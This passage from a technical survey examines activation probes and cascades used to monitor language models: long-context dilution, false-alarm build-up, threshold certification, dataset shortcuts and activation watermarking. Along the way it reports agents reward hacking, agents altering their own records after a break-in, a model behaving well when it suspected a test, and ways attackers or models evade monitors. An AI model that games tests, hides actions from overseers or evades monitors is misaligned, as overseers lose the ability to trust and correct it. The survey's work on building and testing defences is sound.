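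Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several whole software projects. To imitate such prompts, the team added large amounts of public code to short requests. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last project.

Averaging can dilute a high score even in a short prompt, so a probe that averages over 900,000 tokens will almost certainly miss such a request.

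An attention probe should do better because it learns to give important tokens more weight. But its weights have to add up to 1, so a large enough number of unimportant tokens can still swamp the important ones. Suppose each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The share of the total weight that goes to the 100 harmful tokens is then:

| Harmless tokens in the prompt | Calculation | Share for the harmful request |
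|---|---|---|
| 900 | 14,800 / (14,800 + 900) | 94% |
| 900,000 | 14,800 / (14,800 + 900,000) | 1.6% |

The probe works on the short prompt but fails on the long one, even though the request and the probe's weights are the same. Tests that use only short prompts would not reveal this failure.

Taking the highest score in the prompt avoids this dilution. In Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design, several scoring heads each find their highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up those scores. However, every extra token is another chance for a false alarm, as with GAVEL's long windows.

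The team chose a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten neighbouring tokens, then takes the highest average in the prompt. A harmful passage of a few words can still raise an alarm because distant text can't dilute it, but an isolated high score has less effect.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
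| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a text monitor | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |

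In Kramár and colleagues' results on long prompts, the attention probe raised no alarms on harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks, although they write that it raises too many alarms. MultiMax did raise too many false alarms, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. The selected probe came close to the same overall error after training on short prompts alone, which matters for a company that expects to retrain its probes often.

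The probe's design affected its error much more than the random starting point of its training did. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. For the median design, this version's error was 0.3 percentage points lower than a typical version's. Switching from the worst design in that comparison to the best lowered the error by 3.9 points. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically improves computer programs, to search for new designs. The best probe it found had an overall error of 2.5% and was about as good as the selected probe.

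According to the paper, the overall error in the table gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. But the printed totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5. With the stated weights, the selected probe's error would be 4.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 3.1%. Flash would still have the lower error, and the selected probe would still be much better than the older designs.

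### When Google's probe asks a language model

The paper is inconsistent about whether probes beat language models. According to one passage, a variant of the selected probe outperforms all the language models, but its error is 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. The probes' advantage is their running cost, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the language models'.

The selected probe and Flash also differ in which attacks they catch best. When the team applied known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training) to harmful prompts, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the attack inside a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Flash was also better at catching attacks that develop over several messages.

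Google's cascade tries to use each detector where it is more reliable. It has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- If the score is above the upper threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack.
- If the score is in between, a language model decides.

Google's version raises an alarm on a very high probe score alone, whereas Anthropic's cascade sends every suspicious exchange to the classifier and combines the classifier's score with the probe's. Skipping the second check saves computation but leaves the probe's confident mistakes uncorrected.

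Sending 8% of prompts to Flash produced a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that sent fewer prompts to Flash also had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, which would mean sending roughly 2% of prompts. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, presumably because its answers began to override correct classifications by the probe.

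Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash worked better than pairing it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, even though the team counted Pro's hidden reasoning as free. These comparisons are uncertain because the error bars of most of the cascades overlap and the team found the best settings by trying thresholds on the test data. The large saving in cost is much more certain than the small gain in accuracy.

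### Goodfire: monitoring models that someone else built

Goodfire develops tools for understanding what happens inside AI models. It has no leading chatbot of its own, so its monitors have to work on other developers' models. That is possible when a developer publishes the weights, as the Beijing company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that the licence lets other organisations run Kimi K3 on their own computers. Moonshot can't monitor the model there, so those organisations have to provide their own monitoring. In a government test, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it initial access.

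Goodfire's September 2026 study is about reward hacking, in which a model games the test that grades its work instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might look up the expected answers or exploit a bug in the grading program. Because training rewards high scores, it can teach the model to do this more often.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests for agents, depending on the model and the test. These rates reflect a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution after an instruction to solve the problem independently, which is clearly cheating, but also recognising that a task is an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a careful programmer might do without cheating.

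To build the detector, the researchers computed a concept vector for reward hacking from simple artificial code examples. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that scored highest along this vector. One described computer makers designing machines to do well on a speed test instead of in normal use. Another described an image-processing program that hid information in its output so that it could cheat later.

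Neither passage contains code like the training examples, so the direction seems to represent something more general than a programming style, such as the idea of gaming a measurement. But both passages describe cheating by someone else. A monitor based on this direction could therefore raise an alarm when an honest agent writes about cheating, for instance while checking another program for it. The passages support Goodfire's interpretation of the signal, but they don't show how often the monitor's alarms would be correct.

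The study compares the probes with a language model that monitors the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes before acting. Goodfire reports that the probes caught reward hacking that this monitor missed, and that they worked well beyond their training data. A chain-of-thought monitor depends on the agent writing down what it is about to do, and an agent can leave out the relevant step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records after breaking into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

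Goodfire also argues that language-model judges cost too much for this job, noting that Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts in a recent investigation of security incidents. With a probe, a developer could check every training attempt as it happens and pause any in which the agent starts cheating. Frequent alarms on the same task could also be a sign that the task is impossible or its grading program is broken, so that engineers can fix the problem before the model learns from it.

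A probe takes little compute to run, but getting the activations out of a very large model takes additional work. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes this problem for a model with a trillion parameters. Such models often use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, and they reason over many steps and call outside tools. An organisation that downloads Kimi K3 needs software that can copy its activations without slowing the model down. A developer that monitors its own model can build such software into the system from the start.

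### Anthropic's position in December 2026

Anthropic shares Goodfire's concern about written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, text monitors will have access to less of a model's reasoning, and activation monitors will become more important.

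Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. It now prioritizes research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025.

Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. This limit is sensible if the tools resemble the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed for examining models, because the descriptions those autoencoders produce can include invented details.

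This caution applies to monitors for unspoken misbehaviour, which do a different job from the weapons probe. The probe has a narrow target, thousands of labelled examples and a text classifier that checks what it flags. The monitors have to detect misbehaviour that perhaps nobody anticipated, and the text may offer no way to confirm an alarm. Anthropic's success with the probe is therefore weak evidence that such monitors will work.

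### What owning the model adds

GAVEL and the company systems both start from written text. Anthropic's constitution describes in plain language what is forbidden, and another company could use the same text to generate its own training data. Anthropic trains one probe and one classifier to cover the whole policy, so changing the policy requires new examples and new training. GAVEL keeps its rules separate from its detector, so an operator can combine existing concepts in new ways without further training.

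Owning the model gives a developer several advantages that a shared rule can't provide, and the most valuable may be real user traffic. Anthropic could measure a refusal rate of 0.05% because it had a month of conversations to test on, and Google could check that a probe trained on one product's users worked on another's. Rozenfeld and colleagues had to rely on artificial conversations and public datasets. An outside company that downloads an open model may have no traffic when it sets its thresholds.

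A developer can also use its other models to build the monitor. Anthropic trained its probe on graded scores from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4. Unlike a simple label of harmful or harmless, a graded score can reflect uncertainty about a borderline case. When Anthropic moved from Claude Sonnet 4 in its experiments to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in production, it could build the probe on the new model's activations before relying on it.

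A bank that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers can't use Anthropic's probe, because the probe's weights work only on Claude. It could use GAVEL's rules and excitation texts to train a detector for Kimi K3, or pay a company such as Goodfire to build one. A bank that uses Claude over the internet benefits from Anthropic's monitor, but it needs a text monitor to add its own rules, such as one about investment advice.

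The cascade is the part of the company systems that GAVEL's users could copy most easily. In one test, GAVEL flagged 8.8% of ordinary requests to an assistant, far too many for a system that stops the model at every alarm. But that rate is close to those of the company systems, where Anthropic's probe passes 5.5% of its traffic to the next stage and Google's best cascade passes 8%. If GAVEL sent its alarms to a language model instead of stopping the model, the language model would have to check about one conversation in eleven. The operator could give it the rule and the events that triggered the alarm along with the text.

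## From a detection score to a usable alarm

AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, but an operator uses only one, and each false alarm takes a reviewer's time or interrupts an innocent user's work. In October 2026, Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, published an audit that used four tests to check whether activation monitors with good scores produced alarms an operator could act on. None of the four tests met Gao's standard for a usable alarm.

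### How a good ranking can produce a useless alarm

Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmless prompts and 10 harmful ones. All the harmful prompts score 0.80, while 92 of the harmless ones score lower and 8 score higher. A harmful prompt outranks a harmless one in 92% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of harmless prompts, the threshold has to be above 0.80, and the monitor misses all ten harmful prompts. With a limit of 8%, the threshold could be set at 0.80 and the monitor would catch all ten.

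In the extreme case, a monitor can have an AUROC of 0.95 and still miss every case at a 5% false positive rate (FPR). A change that improves either AUROC or detection at a fixed FPR can also worsen the other. Gao trained one probe to optimize detection only at FPRs up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81.1% of cases instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Gao treats this result as exploratory, partly because the test results were already known. A similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse.

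Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) report a similar mismatch in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained spam detectors on at most ten spam emails and tested them on spam text messages, which the detectors had not seen in training. Adding many ordinary emails to the training data raised AUROC on the text messages by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% FPR by about three percentage points.

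### False alarms over many checks

An agent may call its model dozens of times during one task, and a monitor can raise a false alarm at each call. False alarms build up, as they do in GAVEL's long windows. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Checks in a harmless task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
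|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To keep the risk for a ten-check task at 5%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

Real errors are rarely independent. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per check, the share of safe tasks interrupted over ten checks can range from 5%, if the same tasks trigger the monitor every time, to 50%, if no task triggers it twice. An operator therefore can't predict from the per-check rate alone how many tasks the monitor will interrupt. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures the risk for a whole sequence, counting a false alarm if any step of a safe sequence triggers the monitor.

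In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured the build-up in a simulated workplace. One agent holds a secret, such as a credential for releasing software, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent spends up to 20 rounds asking for it. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a linear probe reads that agent's activations and predicts whether the output will leak the secret.

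On Qwen3-32B the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in episodes where nobody asked for the secret, and the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. But it also raised at least one false alarm in 59% of the episodes where the agent kept the secret throughout, which typically had 23 calls. Independent errors would have produced about 69%, but the false alarms clustered in the same episodes.

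How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If it only sends one call to a reviewer, the reviewer checks 5.5% of the calls in these harmless episodes, which may be acceptable. If it halts the agent, the monitor would stop most harmless episodes. Raghav therefore raised the threshold until only about one harmless episode in twenty had an alarm, and the probe then caught 10 of the 38 leaks. This result is optimistic because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test data. A threshold chosen on the training episodes flagged 29% of the harmless test episodes.

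Halting the agent only when a text monitor agreed with the probe didn't help, and the best pair caught 9 leaks. Both monitors judged the same input, and at such strict settings the text monitor missed most leaks. Raghav recommends sending alarms to a reviewer with different information, such as the agent's drafted reply. This matters for cascades like those at Anthropic and Google, whose second stage is useful only if it can correct the first.

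### The AgentDojo test

Gao's main test used AgentDojo, an environment where agents carry out tasks with tools and some tool results contain instructions planted by an attacker. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B. After the agent received a planted instruction and before it took its next step, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would go on to do what the attacker wanted.

Because a model chooses its tokens partly at random, the same agent may obey the attacker's instruction in one attempt and ignore it in the next. Gao therefore ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent behaved safely, and as a detection if it flagged any attempt in which the agent obeyed. Of the 82 cases that reached the monitor, 75 included at least one safe attempt and 38 included at least one unsafe attempt. The 31 cases with both could count as both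 a false alarm and a detection.

Gao chose the thresholds on separate cases, aiming for false alarm rates of at most 5% and at most 10%.

| Monitor | AUROC | Detected at 5% setting | False alarms at 5% setting | Detected at 10% setting | False alarms at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over the whole request | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0 of 38 | 0% | 4 of 38 | 0% |
| Activations at the last token | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 0% | 20 of 38 | 18.7% |
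| Text monitor | 0.786 | 2 of 38 | 2.7% | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Last token and text combined | 0.799 | 1 of 38 | 0% | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |

At the 5% setting, the monitors caught almost none of the harmful cases. At the 10% setting, three of them caught more than half, but raised nearly twice as many false alarms as intended. For the last-token monitor, Gao calculated that so many false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold. The threshold did not transfer to the test cases even though the agent and the attack were the same and only the users' tasks differed.

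The contrast between 0.922 and 0 of 38 is somewhat unfair, because the first comes from ranking single attempts and the second from counting cases with up to ten attempts each. An operator whose agent tries each task only once needs a different calculation. When Gao used only the first attempt of each case and reset the thresholds, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting and the combined monitor caught 2, with no false alarms in 34 harmless cases. But at the 10% setting, the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used.

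The test also produced only 38 harmful cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Gao labelled the result as insufficiently supported and did not add cases afterwards. Small differences between the monitors are therefore meaningless, but the averaged monitor detected none of the 38 cases, so its true detection rate is unlikely to be above about 9%.

Some users may also face more false alarms than the overall rate suggests. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where its false alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% over all tasks.

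### Better results on single prompts

Two of Gao's tests, on high-stakes prompts and on refusals by Llama 3.2 3B, involved no agent. The table gives the results for monitors that combined activations and text.

| Test | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | Actual FPR | Caught at 10% setting | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |

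False alarms stayed within the limits, and the monitors caught most of the cases, but not the 80% that Gao required at both settings. Gao chose that requirement for this project, and a company with no monitor might gladly accept 72%. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data. Without them, the monitor caught 70.7% and 77.4%.

On high-stakes prompts, the actual false positive rate was far below the limit, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. Gao had only 69 harmless prompts to set it with.

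### Why a 5% limit needs 59 harmless cases

An operator doesn't know a monitor's true false positive rate and has to estimate it from a sample of harmless cases. A cautious method is to score m harmless cases, set the threshold at their highest score, and raise an alarm only above it.

Let s be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below s, which requires every one of the m cases to score below s. Each case has a 95% chance of doing so. If the cases are independent,

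chance of a threshold that is too low = 0.95ᵐ

For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The operator needs 59 cases. With 58, the chance of a bad threshold would be 5.1%. The same formula gives the minimum for other limits:

| Highest acceptable FPR | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

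A larger sample allows a less strict threshold. With 100 harmless AgentDojo cases, Gao could use the second-highest score as the threshold for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit. The high-stakes test had 69 harmless prompts, so only the highest score would meet the 5% limit.

Gao's fourth test, on an agent that works in the customer-management program SuiteCRM, had 23 independent harmless cases for setting thresholds. The activation monitor's AUROC was 0.874, but 23 cases were too few to certify a false positive rate limit of even 10%, so Gao's procedure switched the alarm off. The false positive rate was then 0% only because the alarm was off, which a report could mistakenly present as a success.

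The cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as a single case. They also have to come from the same population as the cases the monitor will later face. The last-token monitor on AgentDojo was certified for a false-alarm limit of 10%, but its false-alarm rate on new tasks was 18.7%. The certificate covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would pass.

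### Testing on datasets left out of training

Fomin (2026) studied a larger change of population in *When Benchmarks Lie*, the earlier work that David and Fomin of Zenity cite. The study used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary requests and emails. Fomin tested a linear probe on each dataset in turn after training it on all the others. Two closely related datasets counted as one, which made 17 rounds. For comparison, Fomin also ran the usual test, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets.

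| Model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the ordinary instructions in one dataset and 17% of the emails from the energy company Enron. Results also varied between models. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are instructions hidden in tool results, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

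The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. An operator can't know the best threshold for an attack nobody has seen, so part of the performance loss on unfamiliar data is unavoidable even when the probe still ranks prompts well.

On ordinary prompts from left-out datasets, the Llama probe's false positive rate was 6.8% at a threshold of 0.5 and 3.7% at 0.9. Zenity Labs' own account of the work, *Looking Inside*, calls this too high for a standalone monitor and recommends using the probe as one part of a cascade.

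Whether the probe beats text monitors depends on the false alarm limit and the type of attack. At a 3% false alarm rate, the probe caught 60% of planted instructions in emails, code and tables, compared with 27% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. At that rate, Llama Guard did better on direct harmful requests, catching 97% compared with the probe's 64%. At a 0.4% false alarm rate, the probe caught only 21% of the planted instructions, compared with 37% for Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier also made by Meta.

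### Learning the dataset instead of the harm

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. If every Enron email in the training data is harmless, a probe can learn that text formatted like an office email is harmless, regardless of the request it contains. To check whether activations contain such clues, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

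Fomin then looked for signs that the attack detector relied on these clues. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret, supplied the inputs for a second version of the detector. For each feature, Fomin compared its weight in the full detector with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn:

retention = smallest value of (weight with one dataset left out / full weight)

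If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.1, so it was useful mainly because of that dataset. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights had a retention below 0.5.

The 14 features may not cause the poor results. Removing them changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 percentage points. Removing the directions that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy, which suggests that those directions also carry some information about attacks.

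*False Sense of Security* (Wang et al., 2025) found the same weakness, with much larger losses. Its worst probe, on Gemma 3 27B, was 99.4% accurate on familiar collections but caught none of the prompts from HarmBench. It was trained on one malicious collection and one harmless one, so it could have separated them by style instead of harm. Fomin's probes were trained on many collections, which probably explains their smaller losses. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) supports this explanation, since its probe for planted instructions did better in unfamiliar settings as the training set grew.

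The models in the study by Wang and colleagues could recognise the harm that the probes missed. When the team asked three of them whether a prompt was safe, they classified at least 96.5% of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts correctly. Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't fix the probes. But the team measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of the missed prompts may have scored just below the threshold and still higher than the harmless ones.

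Developers can use several tests to find out whether a probe has learned wording or format:

| Test | What a bad result means |
|---|---|
| Leave a whole dataset out of training | The probe depends on features of familiar collections. |
| Train a word-counting classifier on the same data | If it does as well as the probe, wording alone is enough to pass the test. |
| Replace the harmful part of a prompt and keep its form | If the probe still flags the prompt, it is reacting to the form. |
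| Reword those harmless versions | If the alarms now stop, the phrasing caused them. |
| Use harmless prompts with alarming words | Alarms show that the probe reacts to vocabulary. |
| Predict the dataset from the activations | High accuracy means that a shortcut is available, though the probe may not use it. |

### What a report on a monitor should state

Gao proposes that any claim about an activation monitor should specify eight things. The table applies them to the main test of GAVEL.

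| Item | Question | Answer for GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What does an alarm indicate? | One of nine kinds of misuse |
| Observability | What could a text monitor read at the same point? | The same conversation |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data? | The conversations are separate from the training texts, but GPT-4.1 wrote both. |
| Timing | When does the monitor decide? | At each token, though the results count an alarm anywhere in the conversation |
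| Unit | What counts as one false alarm? | One harmless conversation with at least one alarm |
| Comparator | Which text monitor did it compete with? | Several, including GPT-4, which caught as much misuse in plain text |
| Calibration | Which data set the thresholds? | 50 misuse conversations of each kind and 20 checked dialogues for each concept |
| Cost | What do the monitor and its alarms cost? | Less than 1% more running time; nobody measured the cost of reviews or interruptions. |

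GAVEL uses a good unit for its false positive rate, the whole conversation. The rate therefore includes errors that build up over 7 to 18 exchanges, but not over a longer session.

Calibration is the weakest item. Rozenfeld and colleagues did not set the thresholds on a separate sample of ordinary traffic. Certifying a 1% limit on false alarms for the nine rules together would take at least 299 independent harmless conversations, plus a new set for the test. The choice of harmless conversations also matters. GAVEL's thresholds met a 5% limit on DialogueSum but not on UltraChat, where the true rate is probably between 6.6% and 11.6%, based on a sample of 500 conversations.

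The identity item is a concern because so much of GAVEL's data is machine-written. Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o-mini to write extra spam for training their detectors. Doubling the examples raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by about ten percentage points, but adding 10 or 20 times as many made the detectors worse, apparently because the detectors learned GPT-4o-mini's style. GAVEL's detector learns from Mistral-7B's rewrites of generated sentences, so the result may not apply directly, but the risk is similar.

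Gao also ranks the claims that evidence can support in three levels. At the lowest level, a probe can predict something from activations on new data. The next level requires a clear improvement over a good text monitor with the same information, and the highest requires an alarm that meets its limits at a threshold fixed in advance. Gao places the high-stakes and refusal tests at the middle level and both agent tests at the lowest. Gao did not grade GAVEL, but its main test would probably reach only the lowest level because it tied with GPT-4 on plain text.

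On Mistral-7B, with nine rules and fixed thresholds, GAVEL caught 94% of misuse conversations written by GPT-4.1 and flagged 8.8% of ordinary UltraChat conversations. Testing GAVEL with the same thresholds on scams written by people, and on harmless messages from the same source as the scams, could support a broader claim about its accuracy.

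## What activation monitoring can and cannot secure

A security boundary is a barrier that holds even when an adversary knows how it works and keeps looking for a way through. Memory protection in an operating system, for example, is meant to stop one program from reading another's data, even if someone wrote the first program to get around it. An activation monitor gives no such guarantee. GAVEL missed 6% of the misuse conversations in its main test, though nobody had written them to fool it. A determined attacker can concentrate on whatever the monitor misses, so its miss rate on a fixed set of conversations is a poor guide to how well it would work against one.

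### Why named concepts can't give a guarantee

In program analysis, a checker is sound if it never misses a violation. A monitor that flagged every conversation would be sound but useless, so a practical monitor must also avoid flagging most innocent users.

*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a monitor built on human concepts can catch every case it targets. It cites evidence that a model's writing and the human-language features researchers extract from its activations can both be unreliable guides to what the model computes. For GAVEL's rule "threaten AND taxation" to catch every tax scam, the model would have to represent both concepts whenever it wrote such a scam, and the detector would have to recognise them every time. Better training data can improve the detector, but it can't help if the model sometimes writes a scam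 without representing anything that matches the English word "threaten". Nothing in a model's training forces its internal categories to match people's words.

GAVEL has trouble with discreet tax scams, which may only hint at a threat. This gap is mild because a person can notice it and add an element for veiled hints. A gap would be much harder to close if the model relied on a category that has no name, because nobody would know what to write in the excitation texts.

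The argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that such gaps are common. GAVEL's detector was trained on English texts and still caught most of the misuse in Spanish and Mandarin, so some of the model's categories must match human concepts fairly well.

### Isolation and data tracking underneath

If monitors can't be sound, any guarantee has to come from lower-level controls that don't depend on interpreting the model. The simplest is isolation. An agent with no network connection can't send customer records to a stranger, whatever it is computing.

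Many agents need some access to be useful, and an operator can track how data flows through them. The software labels each piece of data, passes the label on to everything computed from it, and blocks forbidden combinations. For example, it can prevent text from an unknown web page from determining who receives a payment.

Language models make this difficult because any token in the input can influence any token in the output. Once an agent has read one untrusted page, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and a strict system would block all of it. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, calls this "taint explosion". Its alternative, Geometric Information Flow, examines how a particular output, such as the address in an email the agent is about to send, changes when a passage of the input changes slightly. It then calculates an upper limit on how much information can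 have passed from the passage to the output. DAPLab reports that the method caught nearly all the violations in tests with planted instructions and privacy leaks. A computer-checked proof supports the measure, but only for small changes to a given input.

Like an activation monitor, Geometric Information Flow needs access to the model's internals. But it doesn't require anyone to name what it finds there, so the objection about human concepts doesn't apply to it.

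However, isolation and data tracking do little against the misuse that GAVEL targets. When an authorised user asks a chatbot for a phishing email, the answer goes back to that same user, so no data has gone where it shouldn't. There may be no sound control to back up the monitors against this kind of misuse, and a company has to rely on the model's refusals and on monitors that can fail.

### What a fallible layer adds

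The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and "other available evidence". Activations fall into the last category. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly known. In practice, activation monitors are used alongside several older kinds of monitoring. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) list traditional security and network monitoring, and language models that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Their tests of new models indicate that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. This is a reason to look for additional signals, but it doesn't show that activations will provide a good one.

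The usual reply to the soundness argument is that no other monitor is sound either. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which researchers at several AI companies endorsed, describes all known oversight methods as imperfect and recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other methods. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, cites the same argument from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks reading a model's internals is worthwhile if it gives some signal and its errors differ from those of other oversight methods.

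A monitor that misses some harmful steps protects better against a long attack with varied steps than against a single harmful question. Suppose it misses 30% of harmful steps. An attack that needs only one harmful answer then goes unnoticed 30% of the time. If an attack needs five harmful steps and the misses are independent, the monitor misses all five only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But an attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again, and then the chance of missing the whole attack could be close to 30%.

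Henry also describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which activations helped researchers interpret a clean test result. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers then changed its activations to reduce this suspicion. Some of these changes made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of cases, while random changes had no such effect. The clean result had therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test. A text monitor could have detected the suspicion, since the model wrote it down, but could not have measured its effect on behaviour.

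Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* that models can sometimes alter their activations in ways that weaken monitors. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave the study of attacks on GAVEL's cognitive elements to future work.

### A detector with a secret key

An attacker who has a copy of a monitor can test prompts in private and send only the ones that pass. Anyone can download text monitors such as Llama Guard. A probe on an open model isn't much safer, because an attacker can train a similar one. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by making the detector depend on a secret.

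An ordinary probe looks for a direction that the model already uses. Activation watermarking picks a direction at random and trains the model to use it:

1. The operator generates a random vector w from a secret key, with as many numbers as an activation at the chosen layer.
2. The operator fine-tunes the model on harmful and harmless answers. Training pushes activations towards w in harmful answers and away from it in harmless ones.
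3. In use, the software measures how closely each token's activation points along w, and raises an alarm if the average for the answer is too high.

The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity c. At each token, training tries to reduce this penalty:

- harmful answer: change in predictions − λ × r × c
- harmless answer: change in predictions + λ × r × c

The first term compares the model's next-token predictions with the original model's, so that the model's writing stays much as before. The constant λ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight r rises from 0 to 1 over the answer, because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on.

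Detection also gives later tokens more weight. If four tokens have similarities of −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, their weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The score is

(−0.025 + 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 2.5 = 0.37,

compared with 0.25 for a plain average.

An attacker may know the whole procedure without knowing the direction w. She can watermark her own copy of the model with another key, but two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so an answer that avoids her direction might not avoid w.

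Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The ordinary probe in the table used the same training data and layer as the watermark. All thresholds were set for a 1% false positive rate. The figures are the share of harmful answers each monitor missed.

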